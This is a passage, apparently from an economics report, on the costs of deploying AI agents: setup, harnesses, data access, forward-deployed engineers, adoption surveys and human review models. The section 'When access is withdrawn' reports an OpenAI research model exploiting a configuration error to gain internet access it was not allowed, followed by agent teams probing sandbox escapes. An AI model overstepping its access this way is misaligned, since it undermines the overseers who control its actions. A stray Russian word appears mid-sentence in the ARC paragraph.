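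The paper builds on *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks were for tasks worth automating at the costs of the time. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers expected automation to come in two phases, a disruptive first one for tasks already worth automating and a slower one that depends on new business models or much cheaper AI. The newer paper changed both the model and the data, so the fall from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive in two years.

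It is doubtful how much of this applies to language models. Li and colleagues argue that the same logic holds because these models also have diminishing returns to training. But the firm in their paper fine-tunes a separate model for every visual judgement, while most of Pan's teams never fine-tuned at all. A company that rents a language model shares its largest fixed cost with every other customer but still pays for its own rules, examples and tests, so it falls between the paper's two extremes. The $3.49 million is probably far too high for a team that only writes prompts. Running costs, which are minor in computer vision, can matter more for an agent that works for hours on each case.

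### Can a general model do without the setup?

A good enough general model might make most of this work unnecessary. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 off-the-shelf models on eight simple tasks that economists use in experiments, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. The models got a screenshot and one plain prompt, with no fine-tuning or examples. The two best models averaged 82.5%, and 20 attempts at a task with these models cost less than 25 cents on average. Because there is almost no setup cost to recover, the break-even volume is close to zero.

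Accuracy varied by task, though. Averaged over all the models, it was 100% on addition but 27% on counting the zeros in a grid and 25% on a small sudoku. Some failures may come from the test's limit of 2,048 tokens for reasoning and answer together, which is tight for a sudoku. Using the best model for each task raised the average to 93.1%. To choose those models, Belotti and colleagues needed a small test set of 20 scored attempts by every model on every task. This was cheap here because a computer could check every answer.

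The screenshots also contained everything a model needed to know, whereas a food claim doesn't contain the insurer's rules, and a more intelligent model can't deduce them. It could ask for them or find them in old files, which would save the insurer some writing. The results in *SkillsBench* fit this distinction fairly well. The strongest system, built on GPT-5.5, still gained 16 points from written procedures. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8 points, compared with 11 for the older Opus 4.7 in the same scaffold. The benefit may therefore shrink as models improve, but this is a single pair of models, and both have newer successors.

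GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve completely, appear to be strong evidence for scaffolding. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The второй result also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

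The harness seems to have mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which gained from the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

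Neither feature is specific to these games, so this doesn't show that AI needs a lot of fitting before it does useful work. Nobody wrote down the rules of each puzzle, labelled examples or fine-tuned the model on them. The same settings could help an agent that processes claims or writes software. OpenAI develops them once and every customer can switch them on, so their cost per task is close to zero, as in the first column of the sharing table with a very large number of firms.

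The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore measures the value of good general-purpose scaffolding and is very weak evidence about the cost of fitting an AI to one job. If anything, it suggests that the cost is not high, because the improvement needed no work on individual games, though it had looked as if it might. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%, using the company's general agent software. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's because it is a vendor's own result.

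The games also differ from office work in that a player can discover the rules by trial and error. An insurer's AI could only learn the limit for spoiled meat that way by paying real customers the wrong amount, so someone has to tell it the limit or give it access to the document that contains it.

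## Giving AI workers access to tools, data and permissions

An adjuster who needs the limit for spoiled meat logs in to a company computer and opens the claims manual. Before an AI agent can read the same manual, someone in the IT department has to create an account for it, decide what the account can open, and store the credentials (a password or digital key) where the agent can use them but outsiders can't.

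Letting the agent use an adjuster's account would be quicker, but the agent could then do everything the adjuster can, including changing a customer's bank details, and the system's log would record the agent's actions under the adjuster's name. With its own account, the agent can read policies and nothing else. The insurer has to write its rules for AI accounts only once, but must create an account in every system the agent uses.

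### Connecting the software

The agent also needs a way to query the policy database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, provides one. A small program called an MCP server connects to each system and lists the available actions, such as looking up a policy, and the information each action requires. The agent's software reads the list, sends a request in the standard format and receives the result.

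Without a standard, every pairing of an AI product with a company system may need its own connector. A company with 4 AI products and 25 systems could need 100 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it needs 29 pieces of software, made up of 25 servers and support for the standard in each of the 4 products. For popular services, the company may not have to build anything. The Russian-language technology site kv.by reported in 2025 that OpenAI's support for MCP let developers connect its models to Stripe, Shopify and Twilio with very little code.

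The insurer's own policy database will probably be harder. Agrawal notes in *What does a Forward Deployed Engineer do?* that the software already in place at a company is often years old. If the database has no way for other programs to query it, engineers have to build one before an MCP server is useful. Someone also has to explain the results to the agent, for example that the insurer uses "status 7" for policies suspended over a missed payment. MCP gives the insurer a standard way to offer actions to an agent, but the insurer still has to decide which actions to offer.

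### Usable records and unwritten knowledge

Once the agent can access the records, it may find that they disagree. Nuthalapati (2026), in *The AI Race Is No Longer About Better Models*, describes a typical case in which one customer appears three times under slightly different names, prices are out of date, and each department has its own version of the facts. A good model can often detect that two addresses conflict if it has both, so his claim that an AI system can't spot any of these problems is too pessimistic. But the model can't tell which address is right unless the insurer has a rule about which system to trust or lets it ask the customer.

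Nuthalapati also cites two figures from the research firm Gartner. In one survey, 63% of companies either did not manage their data in the way AI needs or were unsure whether they did. Gartner also predicted that, by the end of 2026, companies would abandon 60% of AI projects that lack suitable data. The survey figure does not separate the two groups of companies, and neither figure measures the cost of cleaning the data.

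The insurer pays for most of the cleaning once per data set. After it merges the three customer records, every task that uses the customer list benefits. But staff will keep entering new errors, so a small part of the cost is ongoing.

Some of the information an agent needs isn't recorded in any system. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices whose clinicians spend hours a day on documentation and insurance approvals. The engineers start by sitting down with clinicians and IT staff, because the clinicians know where the time goes during a shift. At the insurer, an adjuster might mention that one regional office emails its photographs instead of uploading them. An agent that doesn't know about this unrecorded habit would reject every claim from that region for lack of evidence. Most knowledge of this kind applies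 to only one task, and collecting it takes up the time of the people who do that task best.

### Approval and redesigned work

The customer's security and IT teams have to approve an AI system before it goes live, and Agrawal says test results often persuade them. The insurer checks the AI supplier's contract and data protection once, but it checks each connection separately because a weather service and a payment system carry very different risks. Lawyers may then need to review each new kind of decision.

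In a Goldman Sachs survey of former participants in its small-business programme, about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Going without a policy lowers setup costs, but a firm may face higher costs later if something goes wrong.

The last job is to redesign the work around the AI. If the agents finish a claim in five minutes but the reviewer opens the queue only on Fridays, the customer will hardly notice the improvement. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. A respondent's organisation counted as a "high performer" if AI accounted for at least 5% of its operating profit and had brought it "significant" value. Nearly three quarters of high performers had fundamentally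 redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others.

This is weak evidence that redesign produces profit. There were only 92 high performers, they estimated AI's share of profit themselves, and a firm that is already making money from AI can more easily afford to reorganise. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising and has a stake in the business OpenAI set up to install AI at other companies (OpenAI, 2026).

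For the insurer, the costs of access fall roughly like this:

| What the AI needs | Once per firm | Once per system | Once per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and credentials | Rules for AI accounts | An account in each | Any extra permissions |
| Software connections | Choice of a standard | A server or connector | Any missing actions |
| Usable records | Rules on which source to trust | Cleaning | Any new fields |
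| Unwritten knowledge | Little | Meaning of codes | Most of it |
| Security and legal approval | Check of the supplier | Check of the connection | Authority to decide |
| Redesigned work | Little | Little | Nearly all of it |

If F is the cost per firm, S the cost per system and T the cost per task, then n tasks that use k systems between them cost

F + kS + nT

Suppose the one-time cost F is $50,000, the cost per system S is $20,000 and the cost per task T is $60,000 (all invented). One task that uses three systems costs $170,000. Ten tasks that share eight systems cost $810,000, or $81,000 each. The average keeps falling as the firm adds tasks, but it can't go below T, or $60,000. Better standards like MCP reduce S but have very little effect on T.

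### How long it takes, and who does it

AI companies now send their own staff to do much of this work. These staff, called forward-deployed engineers (a job title from the software company Palantir), work inside a customer's organisation until the system is in use. OpenAI launched its Deployment Company in May 2026 with more than $4 billion of investment, and agreed to buy Tomoro, a firm with about 150 such engineers and deployment specialists. A second purchase brought the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). A typical project begins with a study of where AI would help most. The customer then picks a few workflows, and the engineers connect OpenAI's models to the customer's "data, tools, controls, and business processes".

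Anthropic announced a similar venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs a week before OpenAI announced its own. Anthropic said that using its Claude models in a company's core operations takes hands-on engineering and "deep familiarity with how each business runs", and that mid-sized companies lack the staff to do this. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* puts the venture's funding at $1.5 billion. IT Brew's *What it's like to work in tech's hottest new role* reports that Amazon put $1 billion into its own deployment unit and Microsoft put $2.5 billion into one.

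The best available figure for project length comes from Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's internal deployment team. He says projects last from months to years, with one to five engineers on each, according to Zhao Ying's Chinese-language article on OpenAI's "FDE company" (2026), which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. If that means three months to two years, a project takes between about 60 and 2,500 engineer-days. At the $1,000 a day assumed earlier for an engineer, that costs between $60,000 and $2.5 million. At a saving of $15 per claim, the insurer would need between 4,000 and about 167,000 claims to recover that cost.

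This range covers more than access, because the same engineers also write prompts and tests. A project can also last longer than the time until the AI first does useful work, since a two-year project may include several workflows, some of them running after a few months. Davidson's definition of tasks that AI can "readily" perform allows a year for setup, and we can't tell from Jarvis's answer how many deployments would take longer.

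One of the cases in Zhao's article suggests that know-how can be scarcer than labour. The Spanish bank BBVA already had the data and the staff, and had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk. A single OpenAI engineer then showed its team a design in which some agents check the output of others, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. Such know-how also carries over to other customers. OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* says the team uses its projects to define repeatable designs, tests and integrations.

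Few people have that experience for now. Barron's, a financial magazine, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 800 deployment engineers in mid-November 2026, according to Mint. Neither company publishes a number, so Barron's based its estimate on LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions. If these engineers worked in teams of three and each project took six months, they could complete about 530 projects a year. By comparison, OpenAI says that more than a million businesses have adopted its products.

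Consultancies and the customers' own staff do most of the rest, and they are hiring too. TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* cites a count of about 1,200 US advertisements for the role in 2025 and 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026. Agrawal cites figures from the job site Indeed showing a rise from 643 in April 2025 to more than 5,300 a year later. The two counts must measure different things, since Indeed's figure for April 2025 alone is over half of the other count's total for that year. Some of the growth is probably existing jobs being given a new title, as a Gartner analyst told IT Brew that the job resembles older ones such as solutions engineer.

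The supply of engineers might catch up fairly soon. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 of them by the end of 2027, which is only $10,000 each. On the same assumptions as before, they could do about 6,700 projects a year. Until supply catches up, firms that want to install AI at the same time will compete for the same engineers, and each will pay more than it would have alone. TechRadar mentions a sharp rise in wages for the role.

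The billions spent on these ventures show that AI companies think deployment is hard enough to be worth doing for their customers. But the total isn't a measure of what a deployment costs, because part of the money goes on buying other firms and part of the motive is to keep customers. An analyst quoted by Mint calls the ventures "land-grab vehicles" and says the land is "operational dependency". An AI company might pay for integration work even if the work were cheap, to keep the customer from connecting a rival's model.

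### Failed projects

Mint also repeats a claim from a July 2025 MIT report that 95% of companies had seen no return on their AI investments. This is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's survey from the same summer, in which over a third of respondents attributed at least some operating profit to AI. If respondents to both studies answered honestly, the studies must count very different things as a return. Even if the 95% figure is correct, it doesn't show how many projects failed because of poor access to data or software and how many were bad ideas. Models have also improved for more than a year since the report.

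PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* reports a Gartner forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk controls. The rising costs could include integration, but they could also be the price of tokens, and unclear value is a separate problem from either.

### What adoption figures measure

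In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure stayed at 22% among smaller organisations. Across organisations of all sizes, 37% reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the year before. Because the 40% covers only large organisations and the 37% covers all sizes, the two figures don't show whether large firms profit from their agents. Organisations that reported scaling agents may also be doing so in only one department. The respondents are individuals from 97 countries who answered an online questionnaire, and McKinsey did not check their answers against company accounts.

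The US Census Bureau has a much better sample. It surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a panel of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The measured share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). It then jumped to about 18% in November 2025 because the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Figures from before and after this change are therefore not comparable.

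With the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the small consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 24.6% by early October. These figures count firms equally, whatever their size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special winter 2025–26 supplement to the survey, finds that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers. Most of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions.

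Estimates of AI use can vary widely with the sample and the question. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of 2,473 small-business owners used AI in August 2026, several times the Census share. All of them had taken part in a business training programme, so they are an unusual group. Only 18% of the users said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

### Why slow adoption doesn't prove high costs

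The Census Bureau can count a firm as a "yes" because one employee drafted one email with a chatbot, even if the firm has none of the connections or approvals in the table. A firm counted as a "no" may never have looked into what those would cost. It may have too few claims to make automation worthwhile, have tried a weaker model two years ago and given up, or be waiting for next year's model. Computing costs also hold some firms back. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs, including tokens, had limited their use of AI.

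If setup is a fixed cost, larger firms should adopt AI more often, and they do. In Willison's chart of the Census data, averaged over six surveys to October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. But larger firms would have higher adoption rates even if setup were free, because a firm counts as using AI if it has a single user. If each group of 20 employees had an independent 10% chance of including a user, a firm with 250 employees would have a 73% chance of having at least one.

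Firms' own plans are more informative. According to a note by the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June the adoption rate matched. In the winter supplement, firms' answers implied 22% within six months, and the July figure was about 22%. If integration regularly took much longer than firms expected, adoption should have fallen short of these plans. For light use, then, deployment seems to go roughly to schedule. (Total numbers can match even if some firms were late and others started unexpectedly.)

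Expectations about replacing staff have been much less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Slow progress on deeper integration could explain the gap, but so could managers using the time saved for other work. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare firms with the same task and potential savings, only some of which already had the connections and clean data. If the firms that had them automated much sooner, integration costs would be the likely reason for the gap.

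### When access is withdrawn

An AI worker can also lose access after setup is complete. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI then paused training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

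During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses the agents found. It has since resumed training, but now bars internet access when training its most advanced models, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. Some weaknesses may remain. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

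GATE's formula for the number of AI workers has no place for such an event. One way to include it is to add a term for access:

N_i = a_i × C_i / R_i

Here a_i is 1 if the AI has the access that task i requires and 0 if it doesn't. With 1,000 units of compute and 2 units per worker, there are 500 AI workers while access lasts and none when it stops. Without access, doubling the compute still gives zero workers. Free reallocation limits the loss because the owner can move the chips to work that doesn't need the missing access, but only if such work is available and already set up.

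Keeping access safe also uses compute. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring of models with tools would add about 20% to compute use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If that applied to the example, each AI worker would need 2.4 units instead of 2, so the same compute would support about 417 workers instead of 500. A company might accept that loss to reduce the risk of a complete stop, which would be far worse.

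OpenAI's pause affected its own research. If a supplier imposed a similar pause on its customers for 11 days, an insurer that handles 100,000 spoiled-food claims a year would build up a backlog of about 3,000. To avoid that, the insurer needs either adjusters who can still do the work or a second supplier's model. MCP makes the second model cheaper to connect because both models can use the same servers, but the insurer would have to approve and test the second model before the first one stopped.

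## Human review and the cost of errors

Once the insurer's AI agents have their access and claims start to arrive, supervision is the main remaining cost. At $15 a review, an insurer that reviewed every one of its 100,000 annual claims would spend $1.5 million a year on review. That is ten times the $150,000 cost of fitting the model to the task in the earlier example.

### The cost of one finished claim

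Suppose the AI drafts a decision, which costs c in compute, and a reviewer checks it, which costs h. With probability p the draft is right and the reviewer approves it. Otherwise it is wrong. The reviewer misses a share m of the wrong drafts, and each missed one causes a loss of L, such as an overpayment that nobody recovers. The reviewer catches the rest, and an adjuster then does those claims by hand at a cost of w each. The expected cost of one finished claim is

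c + h + (1 − p)[(1 − m)w + mL]

For a claim more complicated than spoiled food, the numbers might be c = $0.50, h = $15, p = 0.7, m = 0.1, w = $50 and L = $200 (all invented). That gives

$0.50 + $15 + 0.3 × (0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $200) = $35

An adjuster working alone would cost $50 a claim, so using the AI saves $15 a claim even though it gets three in ten wrong. Compute makes up less than 2% of the $35 that each claim costs with the AI.

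| Change | Cost per claim | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35.00 | |
| Compute costs half as much | $34.75 | $0.25 |
| The reviewer misses half as many errors | $32.75 | $2.25 |
| Review takes half the time | $27.50 | $7.50 |
| The AI makes half as many errors | $25.25 | $9.75 |

Halving review time saves 30 times as much as halving the price of compute. A more accurate model saves even more. The insurer may be able to improve accuracy by using more compute, so cheap compute can matter more than the table suggests. If using ten times as much compute per claim halved the error rate, the claim would cost $29.75.

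Faster review only helps if the reviewer stays careful. If skimming halves the review time but raises the share of wrong drafts missed from 10% to more than about 27%, the extra errors cost the insurer more than the faster review saves.

The formula makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the reviewer never rejects a good draft, and a 5% rate of false alarms would add $1.75 per claim. It also sends every rejected draft to a person. If the AI tried again each time instead, and each new attempt was as likely to succeed as the first, the cost would fall to about $29.45. But a model that misread a claim once may well misread it again. The formula also assumes that adjusters make no mistakes, which biases the comparison against the AI. The loss L is an average, so it can depend heavily on rare, expensive errors. Ninety-nine errors of $100 and one of $10,000 average about $200, and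 an insurer could go a long time without seeing the expensive one. The formula also leaves out the cost of waiting for a reviewer.

El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a fuller cost model for software that AI agents write. It adds up the costs of tokens, human oversight and infrastructure, with separate factors for retries and for the growing amount of text an agent has to process as a job goes on. El-Ramly leaves the constants as symbols and has not yet tested the model on real projects, so worked examples based on it are only illustrations, as the claims example here is. The paper cites evidence that one run of a coding task can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. In the claims example, a run that used 30 times the usual compute would cost $15, as much as the review.

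### Checking only some of the work

Without any review, each claim would cost $0.50 + 0.3 × $200 = $60.50, more than the adjuster's $50. Review is worth paying for when

h < (1 − p)(1 − m)(L − w)

The right-hand side is the chance that a draft is wrong and the reviewer catches the error, multiplied by the money saved by catching it. In the example this is $40.50, well above the $15 cost of a review, but it shrinks as the model improves. Once the AI gets more than about 89% of claims right, checking every claim costs more than the errors it prevents. At 95% accuracy, a claim costs $18.75 with review and $10.50 without.

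An insurer with such a model could switch to checking a random sample of claims. This prevents few errors, but it shows how often the AI is wrong. Estimating an error rate of around 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 400 reviews, or $6,000, whether the insurer handles 10,000 claims or a million. Sampling therefore makes review a nearly fixed cost. Sampling can't reveal mistakes that the reviewers don't recognise.

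Another option is review by exception, where a rule or a score picks out the claims that a person should see, such as large payouts or those with missing documents. If the rule flags 40% of claims for the model that gets 70% right, and those include 80% of the wrong drafts, the average cost is $34.10, hardly better than reviewing everything. If they include 90% of the wrong drafts, the average cost falls to $30.05, while reviewing a random 40% of claims would bring it to $50.30. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on how well the rule finds errors, and building a good one requires old claims on which someone has already marked the mistakes.

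A third option is a checkpoint, a review partway through a job that can catch a mistake before later steps build on it. Its value depends on how errors accumulate.

### Errors across a chain of steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability q^n. At 95% per step, it completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. At 99% it does so 82% of the time, and to succeed nine times in ten it needs about 99.5%. An error counts here only if the agent fails to notice and fix it. The formula is also too pessimistic if mistakes tend to come together, because an agent that has understood the job properly may get all 20 steps right.

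Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic model on this arithmetic. A firm can have a person do a step, have AI do it and a person check it, or let AI do several steps in a row and have a person check only the last output. The last arrangement is a chain. When the check fails, the AI starts the chain again, so the expected human time is

t / (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n)

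where t is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the final output once. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra check. It only lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. In one of the paper's examples, a job has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

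If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4. If AI does all three in a chain, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. AI is bad at step 2, but giving that step to a person would require someone to do or check step 1 as well, which takes 25 either way.

This saving depends on the reviewer catching every error. The chain succeeds in 26% of attempts, so the reviewer sees nearly three bad outputs for every good one. If the reviewer missed 10% of the bad ones, about 22% of accepted outputs would be wrong. If AI did only step 3 and humans made no errors on the other steps, the share would be about 1%. The example also assumes that checking the final output takes the same time regardless of how many steps produced it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that chains would still save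 time if each added step made the check slightly longer.

The same assumptions give a rule for spacing checks. For a job of n equally difficult steps, with a check of h minutes after every k steps, the expected checking time is

(n / k) × h / q^k

which is lowest when k = −1 / ln q. For 20 steps at 90% each and five minutes per check, it works out like this:

| Number of checks | Steps between checks | Expected checking time |
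|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 minutes |
| 2 | 10 | 29 minutes |
| 4 | 5 | 34 minutes |
| 20 | 1 | 111 minutes |

The best gap between checks is between nine and ten steps when each step is 90% reliable, and about 99 steps at 99%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets a company place its checks roughly ten times as far apart. But at this spacing, only 37% of blocks pass their check, and if the reviewer misses a tenth of bad work, about one accepted block in seven would be wrong. Real checks should therefore be closer together, and a check should always come before a step that is hard to undo, such as a payment.

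The order of the steps also affects whether AI saves time. Another example in the paper has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does better are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the total falls to about 24.

To see whether firms behave this way, Demirer, Horton and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with Anthropic's data on what people use AI for. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so a language model put them in sequence. They also used business processes whose order practitioners had documented. In both sources, the steps that AI does are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance, and AI is more likely to do a similar step in a workflow where it also does the neighbouring ones. This fits the theory, but shared integration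 assets could produce the same pattern, because neighbouring steps often use the same systems.

### Reliability and the length of a task

METR, one of the two evaluators that examined OpenAI's security, also measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

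A company couldn't leave such a model alone with 16-hour tasks, because half the results would be failures. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour, the chance of success halves with every 16 hours of work, and 80% reliability requires tasks of about five hours. METR instead fits a curve in which the odds of success depend on the logarithm of task length. In a simple version of that curve, the odds are inversely proportional to length. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, so the task has to be a quarter as long. These are calculations from the 16-hour figure, not METR's measurements:

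| Required success rate | Same risk every hour | Odds inversely proportional to length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |

The gap is wider still if success depends less on length. If the odds of success fall only with the square root of length, tasks can be at most an hour long for 80% reliability. Length matters less when tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, since a model may fail at some short tasks for other reasons.

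Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's figures for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming such a regular curve. Tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. This means no single ratio converts a 50% horizon into an 80% one. For example, a model that succeeds on 70% of half-hour tasks might reach 80% only on tasks of a minute or two.

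METR's tasks also have outcomes that are fairly easy to score. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like this is more expensive to supervise because the AI fails more often and reviewers take longer to spot the failures.

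At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). A benchmark that allows no help might have counted many of these successes as failures. The figure doesn't show how long people spent helping, which could have ranged from a one-line correction to an hour of debugging.

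*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, examines OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks its AI can complete with 80% success. Naam finds that this length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with a clear right answer. This is plausible and consistent with the results on open-ended work, but five months of data from one company is limited evidence for rejecting a trend.

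### Why firms might stop checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human checking to become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as compute gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. More and more work therefore falls into what they call the "runaway risk zone", where it is cheap for AI to do but too expensive for people to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that competition will push firms to deploy AI there without verification, because each firm keeps the gains while part of the hidden damage falls on others.

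They also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink, because people learn to judge claims by handling routine ones for years, and AI takes over those first.

The claims example shows how a firm could reach this point through ordinary cost-cutting. Suppose half of the $200 loss from a missed error falls on the customer, so the insurer counts only $100. With review, each claim costs the insurer $0.50 + $15 + 0.3 × (0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $100) = $32. Without review, it costs $0.50 + 0.3 × $100 = $30.50. Dropping the review saves the insurer $1.50 a claim but raises the combined cost to insurer and customer from $35 to $60.50.

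The insurer loses money when the AI overpays a claim, but the customer bears the loss when it wrongly refuses one, unless the customer complains. An insurer that considers only its own costs would therefore keep checking payments and stop checking refusals. Making firms liable for such losses, as Catalini and colleagues recommend, would raise the insurer's share of L and make reviewing refusals worth paying for again.

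Two parts of the argument are weaker. In the example, skipping review lowers the total cost once accuracy is above 89%, even when the insurer bears every loss, so less checking doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. The claim that verification stays expensive is also too general. A program can test in seconds whether another program runs faster, and in Allianz's Project Nemo an audit agent summarises each case for the person who decides it. Such help could reduce review time a lot, although a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss its errors.

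### Code review under pressure

The argument is easiest to test in software, because the systems that store code also record who reviewed it. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, and a colleague normally reviews each one before merging it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) stud­ies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

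Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. They could do this because developers started using the tools at different times. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level increased output by a factor of 1.46. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but its true size remains uncertain.

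The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Much of the checking moved to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
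| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Careful review stayed about constant while output grew, as Catalini and colleagues would predict.

The predicted damage did not appear. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code than a new feature. These measures are crude, as He and colleagues say. A revert only happens when someone notices a problem, and a security weakness can stay hidden for years. The company was also an unusually favourable site because it had its own AI products and set no limit on token use.

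Spending there on Claude Code, the main tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. The amount per pull request had risen more than tenfold in nine months. At $100 an hour, about 12 minutes of a reviewer's time costs the same. The claims example, with compute at 50 cents and review at $15, therefore overstates the cost of review relative to compute for agents that work for a long time on each job.

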